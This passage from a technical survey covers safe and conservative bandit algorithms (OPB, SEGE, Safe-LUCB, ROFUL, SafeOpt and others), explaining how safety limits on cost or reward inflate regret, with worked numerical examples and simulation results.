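The agent does not know R in advance, so it starts with a small guess and restarts with one at least twice as large whenever Hedge's regret exceeds the guess. These restarts raise the regret against the baseline from a constant to order log² T in any environment. Up to logarithms, the regret against the best action is of order √T in the worst case, provided there is a limit on how strongly an opponent can react to the agent's past choices, and of order 1/Δ when the actions have fixed means and the best one leads by Δ.

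Hu and colleagues tested the algorithm on daily returns of S&P 500 stocks from 2015 to 2024. It stayed close to SPY, a fund that tracks the index. It also kept up with NVIDIA, the best-performing stock of the period, better than the usual versions of Hedge did. Full information is realistic here because investors can see the returns of stocks they do not own. In a medical trial, by contrast, researchers see only the effect of the treatment each patient received.

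With bandit feedback, the same plan fails at its first step. An agent that gives the alternatives a weight of 1/R observes one of them only about once in R rounds, and each observation takes a round of play. In the meantime, playing a single-arm baseline provides no information about the other arms.

*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the baseline already randomises, playing every action with probability at least p. The agent can then divide each observed cost by the probability of the action that produced it, which gives an unbiased estimate of every action's cost. With these estimates in place of full information, the phases of increasing weight work again. Expected regret against the baseline is at most 1, and regret against the best action is at most of order √T/p, ignoring logarithmic factors.

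Müller and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order √(T/p), so some dependence on p is unavoidable. For p = 0.01 and a million rounds, the upper bound is of order 100,000 and the lower bound is of order 10,000. A company that already shows each alternative page to 1% of its visitors can use this result to learn from its normal business, but a company that shows every visitor the same page cannot.

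## Trying an unverified action in small proportions

When a limit applies to the cost of each round, the agent cannot save up a safety budget. Pacchiano and colleagues relax the limit to apply to expected cost, so the agent can still test an unverified arm if it plays the safe action often enough. The initial margin determines how often it must play the safe action.

### The mixing rule

Let w be the pessimistic estimate of the unverified arm's mean cost. If the agent plays that arm with probability p and the safe action otherwise, the expected cost of the round is at most

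p·w + (1 − p)·c₀.

If w is above τ, the agent can raise p until this expression equals τ. Solving for p gives

p = (τ − c₀)/(w − c₀) = s/(w − c₀).

Suppose τ = 0.6 and the agent has never tried the arm, so w = 1, the highest possible cost. If the safe action has a cost of 0.5, then p = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the agent tries the new arm in about one round in five. If the safe action has a cost of 0.59, then p = 0.01/0.41, or about 0.024, which is one round in 41.

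With more trials, w usually falls and p rises. If an arm's average cost stays at 0.3, then with the confidence radius used earlier and T = 10,000, it takes 205 trials before w falls to 0.6 and the agent may play the arm freely. An agent without a safety requirement could make those trials in 205 rounds. Under the mixing rule, they take about 560 rounds if the safe action costs 0.5, and about 3,700 if it costs 0.59.

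### How the margin multiplies the regret

When the best action's cost is exactly τ, the pessimistic estimate of that cost stays slightly above τ however much data the agent collects, so the agent always has to mix in some of the safe action.

Suppose that in round t the agent knows the best action's cost to within 1/√t, so that w = τ + 1/√t. The mixing rule gives p = s/(s + 1/√t), and the agent plays the safe action with the remaining probability, 1/(1 + s√t). Each round on the safe action loses r⋆ − r₀, where r⋆ is the best action's mean reward. The expected loss in round t is therefore

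(r⋆ − r₀)/(1 + s√t).

Leaving out the 1 in the denominator can only make this larger, and the sum of 1/√t over T rounds is at most 2√T. The total loss is therefore at most

2(r⋆ − r₀)√T/s.

For a reward gap of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the numbers are as follows:

| Initial margin s | Round in which p reaches 1/2 | Total loss | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | about 184 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 100 | about 760 | 1,000 |
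| 0.01 | 10,000 | about 3,070 | 10,000 |

An agent that never tried the better action would lose 5,000.

This calculation simplifies by counting every round as a sample of the best action, although rounds on the safe action provide no information about it. If the error is 1/√n after n actual trials, the losses for s = 0.5 and s = 0.1 rise to roughly 195 and 900. The bound hardly changes, because the agent spends about 1/(s√n) rounds on the safe action between trials, and these add up to at most about 2√T/s.

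Under the reward floor, the loss due to safety was only an added term. Here 1/s multiplies √T, because the agent must keep playing the safe action while it is unsure whether the best action's cost exceeds τ. If that cost is clearly below τ, w eventually falls below τ too, and this loss stops growing.

### Choosing what to test

With several unverified arms, the agent also has to decide which of them to test. Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, introduced two algorithms for this, and the extended version of their paper improved the regret bounds. The algorithm for separate arms is called OPB, short for optimistic-pessimistic bandit. Each round has three steps:

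1. The agent computes a pessimistic cost and an optimistic reward for every arm. For the safe action it uses the known cost.
2. It finds all the mixtures of arms whose expected pessimistic cost is at most τ. Always playing the safe action is one of them, so there is always something to choose.
3. It picks the mixture with the highest expected optimistic reward and draws an arm from it.

If all the cost intervals are correct, which happens with high probability, every mixture the agent can choose meets the limit. At least one best mixture always contains at most two arms, so with 20 arms the agent has to check only 20 single arms and 190 pairs. When it pairs an arm whose pessimistic cost is below τ with one whose pessimistic cost exceeds τ, the shares follow the mixing rule, with the first arm's pessimistic cost in place of c₀. An agent that has verified a better arm can therefore use that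 arm in the mixture instead of the original safe action.

### Why the reward bonus has to be larger

The regret proof for ordinary UCB relies on the best arm being available in every round. In OPB, the best mixture may be missing from the permitted set because its pessimistic cost estimate can exceed τ even when its true cost does not. The agent may then settle on a worse mixture and never collect the data that would correct the estimate.

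For example, let c₀ = 0.5, r₀ = 0.5 and τ = 0.6. Suppose the agent knows arm B exactly, with a cost of 0.6 and a reward of 0.75. Arm A has the same cost but a reward of 0.9. The agent's averages for A happen to be correct, but they still have a confidence radius of 0.2. A's pessimistic cost is then 0.8, so the agent may play A only a third of the time and must play the safe action the rest of the time. A's optimistic reward is 1.1, which makes the mixture worth 1.1/3 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.70. B alone is worth 0.75, so the agent plays B. It learns nothing more about A, so it plays B in every later round and loses 0.15 per round compared with playing A.

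Pacchiano and colleagues solve this by scaling the two kinds of interval differently. They leave the cost interval as it is, since a wider one would shrink the permitted set further, and multiply the radius of the reward interval by a factor b. To see how large b must be, let C be the average confidence radius of the arms in the best mixture, weighted by how often the mixture plays them. The mixture's true cost is at most τ. The estimate may be too high by C, and the pessimistic end of the interval adds another C, so the pessimistic cost is at most τ + 2C. By the mixing rule, the agent may play the best mixture with probability at least

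γ = s/(s + 2C)

if it plays the safe action otherwise.

Diluting the best mixture in this way lowers its expected reward by (1 − γ)(r⋆ − r₀), where r⋆ is now the best mixture's reward. The enlarged bonus adds at least γ(b − 1)C, since one radius may go to making up for an underestimate. The bonus makes up for the loss if

b ≥ 1 + 2(r⋆ − r₀)/s.

This condition no longer contains C. The reward bonus shrinks along with the uncertainty about the cost as data comes in, so the same b works in every round. Because r⋆ is unknown, the agent replaces it with the highest possible mean reward, 1, and sets b = 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/s.

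In the example, b is 11, which raises arm A's optimistic reward to 3.1 and the mixture's value to 1.37, so the agent tests A. No arm can have a mean reward of 3.1, but capping the optimistic reward at 1 would lower the mixture's value to 0.67, and the agent would go back to B. The bonus has to account for both the possible reward from A in this round and the benefit of being able to play A more often once the agent knows its cost better.

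### What the factor means

The larger bonus also makes poor arms look attractive for longer. A UCB agent stops playing an inferior arm once the bonus is smaller than the arm's gap, and a bonus 11 times as large can take up to about 121 times as many trials to shrink that far. In the worst case over all gaps, the regret grows in proportion to b rather than its square. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

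(1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀))·√(KT).

The 1 at the front is the regret of ordinary learning. The numerator, 1 − r₀, is the most the agent can lose by playing the safe action for a round, so caution adds less regret when the safe action is good. The denominator is the initial margin, which determines how much of an unverified arm the agent may mix in. For s = 0.1, b is 11 when r₀ = 0.5 and 3 when r₀ = 0.9. The 2020 version of the analysis set b to 1 + 2/s, which is 21 for both values of r₀.

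The bound is still pessimistic when no arm's reward is close to 1. If the best mixture earns 0.6 and the safe action 0.5, then b = 3 would be enough for s = 0.1, but an agent that does not know this has to use b = 11.

The constants are also large. With four arms, δ = 0.01, r₀ = 0.5 and s = 0.1, the proved bound exceeds the largest possible loss of an agent that never explores if the run is shorter than about 2.4 million rounds. For s = 0.01, this threshold rises to more than 200 million rounds. The theorem therefore shows how regret depends on the margin in long runs, but does not predict the regret of a typical experiment. A lower bound in the same paper shows that some dependence on s is unavoidable.

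If there are several limits, for example on different side effects of a drug, the smallest margin replaces s. A safe treatment that is far below nine limits but very close to the tenth has the same factor as one that is just as close to all ten. The best mixture may contain up to one more arm than there are limits.

The second algorithm, OPLB (optimistic-pessimistic linear bandit), is for the linear setting described earlier, in which each action has d features, but with a second set of unknown weights for cost. The agent keeps one set of plausible weights for cost and another, enlarged by the same factor b, for reward. It may use a mixture if the expected cost is at most τ under the worst plausible cost weights, and it chooses the permitted mixture with the highest expected reward under the most favourable plausible reward weights. Because the agent knows the safe action's cost, it has to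 estimate the cost weights in only d − 1 directions. The available actions can change from round to round, as they do when each patient is different, provided the safe action is always among them.

OPLB's regret is of order (1 + (1 − r₀)/s)·d√T. OPLB also handles separate arms, as the special case with one feature per arm, but its bound then grows with K, while OPB's grows with √K. For 20 arms, OPLB's bound is about 4.5 times as large. The best mixture can also be very hard to compute in OPLB, whereas OPB only has to compare single arms and pairs.

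### When the safe action's reward and cost are unknown

The agent needs r₀ and c₀ to set b. If it does not know them, it first estimates them in the preliminary phase mentioned earlier, in which it plays only the safe action. This phase ends when the average cost plus three confidence radii is at most τ and the average reward plus three confidence radii is at most 1. With high probability, the agent's estimates of s and 1 − r₀ are by then between half and one and a half times the true values. This is accurate enough to keep the regret bound within a constant factor, apart from the reward lost during the preliminary phase.

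According to the proof, the cost estimate takes between 8·log(2T/δ)/s² and 32·log(2T/δ)/s² rounds. In a run of a million rounds with δ = 0.01 and s = 0.1, that is about 15,000 to 61,000 rounds, during which the agent learns nothing about the other arms. With s = 0.01, the estimate would take at least 1.5 million rounds, more than the run contains.

In practice, an agent can often skip this warm-up phase. Pacchiano and colleagues suggest thinking of the safe action as a company's current strategy, so it makes sense to assume that its reward and cost are known. A standard medical treatment may also have years of records. If an action is safe for theoretical reasons but has rarely been used, the warm-up may slow learning more than the mixing does.

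### Simulations

Pacchiano and colleagues tested OPB on randomly generated problems with 5, 10 or 20 arms. The safe arm had zero reward and zero cost, and they drew the other arms' means uniformly between 0 and 1. They tried thresholds of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, with ten problems for each setting. Regret was higher when the threshold was lower, as the theory predicts.

They also used a fixed problem with four arms, whose mean rewards were 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and whose mean costs were 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. The first arm was the safe one. The fourth was the best at every threshold they tried, so the best achievable reward stayed at 0.7 as the threshold fell from 0.8 to 0.2. Regret again grew as the threshold fell, while the expected cost stayed within the threshold and the reward approached 0.7.

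These results are consistent with the 1/s factor but do not isolate it. Since the safe arm's cost was zero, lowering the threshold reduced the initial margin, but it also left the best arm's cost exactly at the threshold instead of 0.6 below it. Either change makes the agent mix in the safe arm for longer. The safe arm's reward was 0 in the first experiment and 0.1 in the second, so the simulations also don't test whether a better safe arm reduces regret.

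### A safe mixture can contain an unsafe action

Chen and colleagues' objection still applies to the mixing rule, because each person experiences one action, not the mixture. They ran mixture-based algorithms for 50,000 rounds on a problem with four arms, whose mean costs were 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The threshold was 0.5, so only the fourth arm was unsafe. In one version, each arm's mean reward equalled its mean cost. Always playing the third arm then gave the same average reward and cost as an equal mixture of the second and fourth, so the algorithms' selection rule did not favour the safe option. The number of times they played the fourth arm grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

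In the other version, the third arm's reward was higher, at 0.6, which made it the best choice on its own. The mixture-based algorithms, including the one by Pacchiano and colleagues, still played the unsafe arm at least 8,000 times. An algorithm by Chen and colleagues that looks for the best single arm played it about 550 times. The paper attributes the difference to the much larger number of possible mixtures, which takes more exploration.

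The comparison counts every play of an arm above the threshold equally, though the excess here was only 0.1. It also ignores that the mixture rule keeps OPB's expected cost below the limit from the first round, while Chen and colleagues' algorithm starts by playing every arm once, regardless of cost. Even so, 8,000 plays are 16% of the run, far more than a brief test.

Whether such plays are acceptable depends partly on what the agent knows at the time. Suppose the cost is 1 if a patient gets an infection and 0 otherwise. A treatment with mean cost 0.6 infects 60% of patients. A mixture also infects 60% if it gives a fifth of patients a treatment that always causes infection and the rest a treatment that infects half of them. Before the draw, a patient faces the same risk either way, so a hospital that accepts the single treatment has some reason to accept the mixture. This argument is reasonable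 while nobody knows which treatment is dangerous. Once the data shows which one is, the hospital knows which patients it is about to infect and could give them something else, but the best mixture may keep using the dangerous treatment indefinitely.

A designer could therefore allow mixing only for tests, and have the agent permanently drop an arm once even the optimistic estimate of its cost exceeds τ. Such an agent's regret might grow in proportion to T when measured against the best mixture, but it need not when measured against the best arm that is safe by itself.

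A limit on expected cost is a poor fit when damage comes from crossing a threshold. Overheating once can damage a battery even if its average temperature is acceptable. Dragazis and Pacchiano tested their realised-cost algorithm on NASA lithium-ion battery data, with current as the action and temperature as the cost.

For harms that add up and fall on one organisation, the limit works best when each round covers many people. Suppose a company independently assigns each of 10,000 users per round to a new feature with probability 0.2. If the feature has a mean cost of 1 and the old version 0.5, the average over all users is 0.6, with a standard deviation of only 0.002 from the random assignment. The company's actual cost is therefore almost the same as its expected cost. With one user per round, the expected cost is still 0.6, but the mean cost of the chosen version is either 0.5 or 1.

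Companies already release software in a similar way. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes a method that limits the share of users who get a new feature so that the total harm stays tolerable, such as losing trips from at most 1,000 users. The harm is the number of users with the feature multiplied by its effect on the chance that a user places an order. With a million users, if the feature could plausibly reduce that chance by five percentage points, the next stage could include 20,000 users, or 2%. If data then shows a drop of at most one point, the share can rise to 10%. As in the mixing rule, the permitted share grows as the worst plausible effect shrinks. The method caps the share at 50%, and a separate statistical calculation governs the final step to all users.

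Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, describe the same trade-off in experiments at LinkedIn. They saw teams lose time by increasing an experiment's share of traffic too slowly and make worse decisions by increasing it too fast. They built an algorithm that recommends when to increase the share.

In these cases a bad feature inconveniences a user, and the company can withdraw it the next day. Testing an action on a small share of people gives much less protection when a single exposure can do lasting damage, because those people bear all of it. If the action comes in doses, the agent can give everyone a small dose instead of giving a few people the full dose.

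## Moving outward from a known safe action

A stricter rule than mixing requires every action the agent plays to meet the limit on its own. As explained earlier, learning is impossible under this rule with separate arms, so trials of one action have to provide information about nearby actions.

Suppose, as a simple example, that an agent chooses a dose x between 0 and 1, with a mean cost of a·x. The agent knows only that the rate a is at most 1. If the safety threshold τ on the mean cost is 0.1, it can start with a dose of 0.1, which is safe even if a is 1. The costs it observes then narrow the range of plausible values for a. The agent may always give a dose of τ divided by the highest plausible value of a, so the permitted dose rises as that value falls.

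Progress is slow at first because a smaller dose shrinks the effect but not the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of a after doses x₁, …, xₙ is 1/√(x₁² + … + xₙ²). A dose of 0.1 provides a hundredth as much information as a full dose of 1. Suppose a is 0.1, which puts the full dose at the limit, and the agent's pessimistic estimate is the true value plus one standard error. The agent may give half the full dose once the standard error falls to 0.1. That would take 100 full doses, or 10,000 doses of 0.1. An agent that raises the dose as soon as the evidence allows reaches that standard error in about 1,000 rounds, because each increase speeds up the next.

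This handicap disappears if the noise shrinks along with the dose. In Dragazis and Pacchiano's model, the agent can divide the observed cost by the known strength of the response, so a small dose reveals as much about a patient's cost as a large one. Most linear models, however, assume noise of the same size for every action.

### The pessimistic safe set

In the linear model, each action x has d features with unknown weights for reward and cost. Trying one action therefore gives information about all actions that share its features. The agent keeps a best estimate of the weights and a region around it that contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ.

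The pessimistic safe set consists of the actions that meet the limit under every set of weights in that region. For a cost limit, an action x belongs to the set if

estimated cost of x + β·w(x) ≤ τ.

Here β sets the confidence level, and w(x) = √(xᵀV⁻¹x) measures how uncertain the agent is about x. The information matrix V is the sum of xxᵀ over all past actions, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. If past actions varied a lot in the direction of x, w(x) is small.

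The set therefore grows mainly in directions that the agent has already tried. If the agent only repeats the baseline action, it learns that action's reward more precisely but nothing about other directions. To learn about those, it has to deviate from the baseline, and the safety requirement limits how far.

### SEGE: a small random step

In *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Khezeli and Bitar (2020) require every action the agent takes to have at least a minimum mean reward. The agent knows a baseline action that earns at least r₀, and the minimum is a fixed amount below r₀. Khezeli and Bitar call this amount an "exploration budget", but the agent cannot save it from one round to the next, as it can with the safety budget of the cumulative rule.

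Their algorithm is called SEGE, short for Safe Exploration and Greedy Exploitation. In each round it does the following:

1. It estimates the weights and finds the action that would be best if the estimate were exact.
2. It plays this action if its pessimistic reward is above the floor and the agent has enough information in every direction. The required amount grows with the square root of the round number.
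3. Otherwise, it explores by playing (1 − ρ) times a safe action plus ρ times a random one.

At first, the safe action in step 3 is the baseline. Once another action has a pessimistic reward of at least r₀, the agent explores around the action with the highest pessimistic reward instead.

The step size ρ has to be small enough that even the worst random action cannot bring the reward below the floor. If the actions form a disk of radius 1 and the weight vector has length at most 1, moving all the way across the disk changes the reward by at most 2. The largest safe step is then half the distance from r₀ to the floor. In Khezeli and Bitar's simulation, the baseline earned 2.24 and the floor was 80% of that, so the distance was 0.448 and the step was 0.224.

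SEGE has regret of order √T·log T and explores in at most order √T rounds. In 250 simulated runs, it never fell below the per-round floor. The algorithm by Kazerouni and colleagues, which only has to keep the total reward high enough, fell below that floor early on, but its regret grew more slowly at first. The baseline in this test earned 93% of the highest possible reward, so the simulation doesn't show how long SEGE would need to move away from a poor baseline.

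### The size of the step and what it teaches

Moradipari and colleagues use the same kind of step for a floor of (1 − α) times the baseline's reward. The random part is a vector of length 1, and S is an upper limit on the length of the weight vector, so the random part can earn as little as −S. With a baseline reward of r₀, the step is safe if

(1 − ρ)·r₀ − ρ·S ≥ (1 − α)·r₀,

which gives ρ ≤ α·r₀/(S + r₀). The baseline's reward may change from round to round. If r is its lowest value and r_h its highest, a step of

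ρ = α·r/(S + r_h)

is safe in every round. For α = 0.1, r = 0.5 and S = r_h = 1, this is 0.05/2 = 0.025. An agent that knows the baseline always earns exactly 0.5 could take a slightly larger step, 0.033.

The information the agent gathers is proportional to the square of the step size. Moradipari and colleagues prove that after N such rounds, the information in even the least explored direction is of order ρ²·N, apart from random fluctuations. With ρ = 0.025, learning in a new direction is 1/0.025² = 1,600 times slower than with full-size steps.

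Randomising between the baseline and the full-size action is much faster. In a linear model, playing the full-size action with probability 0.025 gives the same expected reward as moving 2.5% of the way towards it in every round. But one round in 40 then provides full information, so learning is only 40 times slower:

| Method | Information per round | Rounds needed to match 100 full-size trials |
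|---|---|---|
| Full-size action every time | 1 | 100 |
| Full-size action with probability 0.025 | 0.025 | 4,000 |
| Step of 0.025 every time | 0.000625 | 160,000 |

The stricter rule therefore multiplies the waiting time by a further factor of 40 in this example. A hospital that gives every patient a slightly altered treatment exposes none of them to a large risk, but needs far more patients to learn the same thing.

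### How the cautious phase ends

When the safety requirement is a floor on reward, the agent eventually stops moving in small steps. The best action earns at least as much as the baseline, so its reward is at least α·r above the floor. Once the agent's error is small enough relative to this margin, the best action is in the pessimistic safe set and stays there. From then on, the agent can choose optimistically within the set, much as it would without a safety requirement.

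Moradipari and colleagues show that the number of small-step rounds grows only with log T, where the earlier analysis of SEGE allowed order √T. The main term of their bound is proportional to

1/(ρ²·(κ + α·r)²),

where κ is the smallest gap between the baseline and the best action. If the baseline may already be the best, κ is 0 and the term grows with 1/α⁴, since ρ is itself proportional to α. Halving the permitted shortfall then multiplies it by 16. With the numbers above, two features, noise of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is more than ten million rounds. If the agent knows that the baseline earns at least 0.45 less than the best action, it falls to under a million.

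The simulation results were much more encouraging. With α = 0.2, a baseline reward of 0.5 and a floor of 0.4, the agent's expected reward began near 0.475, stayed above the floor and rose within the first 3,000 rounds. Over 100 runs, SEGE's regret varied far more from problem to problem and grew faster at the start. If the agent does not know the baseline's reward, it can compare a pessimistic estimate of an action's reward with an optimistic estimate of the baseline's. This multiplies the bound by at most (2 − α)², which is less than 4.

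### Safe-LUCB: when the best action lies on the limit

A limit on cost gives no such guarantee. The best action's cost is often exactly at the limit, like that of the full dose in the opening example. The pessimistic safe set then keeps getting closer to the best action but may never contain it.

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* addresses this case with the Safe-LUCB algorithm. All features of the known safe action are zero, so its cost is zero. The agent does not observe costs directly, but it knows how they depend on the weights that determine the reward. In the first phase, it plays random actions from a small set that would be safe for any weight vector of length at most S. In the second phase, it repeatedly picks the most promising action from the pessimistic safe set.

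The paper uses the term "regret of safety" for the extra loss that arises when the best action is outside this set. After E exploratory rounds, the agent knows the safety boundary to within about 1/√E, so each later round may lose about that much. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total regret is

E + T/√E,

which is smallest when E is of order T^(2/3). For a million rounds, this means 10,000 exploratory rounds and a further loss of about 10,000. The general regret bound of Safe-LUCB is accordingly of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms, the same as for the simple method that tests all arms on a fixed schedule.

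The bound improves to order √T if the agent knows that the best action's cost is at least g below the limit. It then needs to explore only until its error is smaller than g, which takes of order 1/g² rounds, up to constants and logarithms. That is 100 rounds for g = 0.1 and 10,000 for g = 0.01. In a run of a million rounds, the general case also takes 10,000 rounds of exploration, so knowing about a still smaller distance would not help.

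In the simplest version of the model, the initial safe set extends at most τ/S from zero. The information from each exploratory round is proportional to the square of that distance, so halving the limit τ can quadruple the number of exploratory rounds needed for the same accuracy.

An agent that does not know g can estimate a lower bound for it during the first phase and stop exploring once the bound is high enough. This variant did better in simulations than assuming that g is zero, although the paper gives no separate regret analysis for it. In one simulated problem, regret grew much faster when the agent skipped the first phase.

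The paper left open whether any algorithm could beat T^(2/3) regret when the best action lies on the limit. Moradipari and colleagues later reported that a modified version of their algorithm has regret of order √T·log T in this setting. The higher rate thus came from separating exploration and exploitation into two fixed phases rather than from the safety constraint.

### ROFUL: first a direction, then a distance

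Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, avoid a separate exploration phase by splitting each decision in two. They assume that if an action is available, any fraction of it is available too, and that the agent observes a noisy cost after each round. Doing nothing costs nothing, so the initial margin s equals the limit τ. Their algorithm, ROFUL, has three steps:

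1. It finds all actions that would meet the limit if their costs were at the optimistic end of the confidence interval, and picks the one with the highest optimistic reward.
2. It scales this action back until even its pessimistic cost is at most τ.
3. It plays the scaled-back action and observes the reward and cost.

The first step can select an action that is unsafe, but the agent only uses it as a direction. Suppose the confidence interval for its cost has a radius of C. Since the optimistic cost is at most τ, the pessimistic cost is at most τ + 2C, and because costs are proportional to the size of the action, the agent may play at least the fraction

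γ = τ/(τ + 2C).

This is the share the mixing rule permits when the safe action has zero cost, except that the agent now plays a partial action every time. With C = 0.05, the agent may go half the way if τ is 0.1 and 83% of the way if τ is 0.5.

Scaling back loses a share 1 − γ of the reward, and the formula for γ implies that this share is at most 2γC/τ. Here γC is the confidence radius of the action the agent plays. Over a run, the radii of the played actions add up to at most order d√T, as in an ordinary linear bandit, so the total loss is at most of order d√T/τ, up to logarithmic factors. Hutchinson and colleagues write b for the limit, so in their notation the safety constraint adds a factor of 1/b to the bound.

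ROFUL is an alternative to the enlarged reward bonus of Pacchiano and colleagues. That bonus is enlarged by a fixed factor, while ROFUL's scaling factor approaches 1 as data comes in. Hutchinson and colleagues compared the two on random problems with ten possible directions, using 30 trials for each of two ranges of limits. ROFUL had lower regret on average in the looser range, where the limit was between 0.25 and 1. In the stricter range, between 0.05 and 0.25, the averages were similar, but ROFUL's results varied more. This agrees with their regret bounds, in which ROFUL does better if the limit is close to the highest possible cost and the agent has overestimated the possible rewards.

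They also study problems where one direction is better than all others by a known amount. The number of times the agent picks a wrong direction then grows only with the square of log T. After that, the agent only has to learn how far it can go, and the main term of the regret falls from d√T/τ to √T/τ. In an ordinary bandit problem, having one clearly best arm reduces regret to order log T, but here the bound still contains √T because the agent has to keep estimating where the limit lies.

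Another of their algorithms drops poor directions in stages. If there are few directions, its bound grows with √d instead of d, but with 1/τ² instead of 1/τ. In a simulation with ten directions, ROFUL clearly outperformed this algorithm, even though ROFUL's bound grows faster with d.

*Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* also scales actions back towards a known safe one, but assumes that a quantum computer can simulate the outcomes. The computer can estimate averages with far fewer queries, so regret grows only with powers of log T. The regret bound still contains the factor 1 + (r⋆ − r₀)/s, where r⋆ is the reward of the best safe action, so a small initial margin still makes the bound larger.

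### Sharing data among agents and tasks

Several agents can pool their results, so each learns from more data than it could safely collect alone. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) studies a network of N agents who all play the same action in each round. Each agent observes its own reward and exchanges numbers with its neighbours until all agents can closely approximate the network's average. They repeat the same action during these exchanges, which adds regret, especially in poorly connected networks.

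When N agents pool their data, averaging divides the noise variance by N, so each step is more informative. Pooling doesn't allow a larger first step, though. The agents still move α·r/(S + r_h) away from the baseline, because that limit depends on what they know before any data arrives.

Afsharrad and colleagues describe the benefit as a regret bound that is lower by a factor of √N. In simulations with two features, the error of the estimated weights after 1,000 rounds was as follows:

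| Number of agents | Error | Error predicted by the 1/√N rule from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00326 | 0.00326 |
| 10 | 0.00106 | 0.00103 |
| 100 | 0.000554 | 0.000326 |
| 1,000 | 0.000517 | 0.000103 |

The first ten agents helped as much as predicted, but going from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference. The same limit appears in the formula for the confidence radius, where only the noise term shrinks as the number of agents grows. In these simulations, that term is about 0.05 for a single agent, while the terms for communication errors and for the prior limit on the weights total about 3.5. Since the radius determines when the agents may stop taking small steps, adding agents could hardly shorten the cautious phase, even though it improved the estimates.

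Their safety requirement also applies to the network's average reward. Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 at each of two hospitals, and a new treatment earns 0.9 at one and 0.1 at the other. The average is still 0.5, so the treatment passes for any α, though it is much worse for patients at the second hospital. If agents serve different people, each group would need its own minimum reward.

*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* lets each task have its own actions and its own floor. It assumes that each task's d weights are a combination of the same k underlying patterns, where k is much smaller than d. The agent first explores every task with small steps around its baseline. It then pools the data from all tasks to find the common patterns, and after that it only has to learn how they combine in each task.

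For M tasks, the paper's regret bound is of order √(k·M·T), compared with d·M·√T for running a conservative algorithm separately on each task. With 100 tasks, 100 features (d) and two patterns (k), the bounds are about 14√T and 10,000√T. In experiments with synthetic data and MovieLens film ratings, the algorithm met the floors and did better than the alternatives.

However, the theoretical gain depends on the strong assumption that the features of the played actions are independent draws from a normal distribution, and so vary in all directions by themselves. The paper acknowledges that this is restrictive after the first phase, when the agent picks the actions that look best. The assumption also explains why the step size barely matters in the bound, where the factor that depends on it stays between 0.87 and 1 for any step from 0 to 1. If a company's baseline is the same action every day,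 its features don't vary in this way, and a smaller step would slow learning with the square of the step, as before.

### SafeOpt and safe regions out of reach

Many real systems are not linear. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt for unknown functions that need only be smooth. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value of each action, with less certainty further from the data. Every action tested must have a value above a safety threshold. Sui and colleagues tried the method on film recommendations and on therapeutic electrical stimulation of the spinal cord.

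The agent starts with a few actions that it knows to be safe. From the current safe set, it tests actions that might be the best and actions near the edge whose results might show that more actions are safe. The edge actions may have low rewards, but without testing them the agent could settle for the best action in a small initial set.

Testing one action can prove others safe if the function changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the agent knows that the function's value at an action is at least m above the threshold, all actions within a distance of m/L must be safe too. The agent can then test one of these and repeat the argument from there.

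Such a chain cannot cross an unsafe region. Suppose the actions are the numbers from 0 to 10, and only those between 4 and 6 are unsafe. An agent that starts at 2 can gradually prove that the actions up to about 4 are safe, but it will never try 8, even if 8 is the best action. It could select 8 without first trying 5, but it has no evidence that 8 is safe, because a smooth function with the same values up to 4 could be disastrous at 8. Separate safe regions pose the same problem as separate arms.

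For this reason, Sui and colleagues prove convergence to the best action "reachable under safety constraints", which may not be the best safe action overall. If the action at 8 earns 0.2 more than the best reachable one, an agent can satisfy the guarantee and still earn 0.2 less in every round than it would at 8.

The assumed shape of the function determines how much the agent can infer about actions beyond a gap. Losalka and Scarlett (2022), in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, point out that for linear functions and polynomials, data from a small area can be enough to learn the whole function. An agent that knows the function is a parabola could work out from the actions below 4 that those above 6 are safe. More flexible models allow for isolated bumps. A function that is zero throughout the initial area may still have a safe bump and an unsafe one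 elsewhere, and the agent can't tell them apart however much data it collects from the initial area.

An agent may need a long time to reach a region even when it can get there safely. If the function stays only slightly on the safe side of the threshold, the agent has to measure each action very precisely and can then move only a short distance. Halving the clearance quadruples the number of trials needed at each step and doubles the number of steps, so the agent needs eight times as many trials in total. Losalka and Scarlett add that the standard guarantee for SafeOpt is worse than this reasoning requires, because its number of trials grows with the number of actions, however close together they are. A simple method that measures every known safe action accurately before expanding the set would have a better guarantee. They still regard SafeOpt as an important algorithm and attribute the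 weakness to its analysis.

### How monotonicity helps

Losalka and Scarlett show that all safe actions become reachable if the agent can control one variable and increasing it never makes an action safer. In a drug trial where safety means keeping toxicity below a limit, this variable could be the dose, while the other variables describe the patient. If toxicity changes continuously and never falls as the dose rises, and a dose of zero is safe for every patient, the agent can start at zero for any type of patient and increase the dose step by step. Every dose below a safe dose is also safe, so the agent can reach any safe dose without passing through an unsafe one.

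In the earlier example of the two regions, this means going around the gap. The agent lowers the dose to zero, sets the other variables to their values in the distant region, and then raises the dose again. It doesn't need to prove anything about the actions in the gap.

Losalka and Scarlett's algorithm, M-SafeUCB, finds the highest dose for each type of patient whose pessimistic toxicity estimate is exactly at the limit. It then tests the most uncertain of these candidates. The algorithm therefore always tests near the current edge of the safe set and doesn't have to work out separately which actions might expand it. In their experiments, which included a pendulum with applied force in place of the dose, SafeOpt could need more than ten times as much computation.

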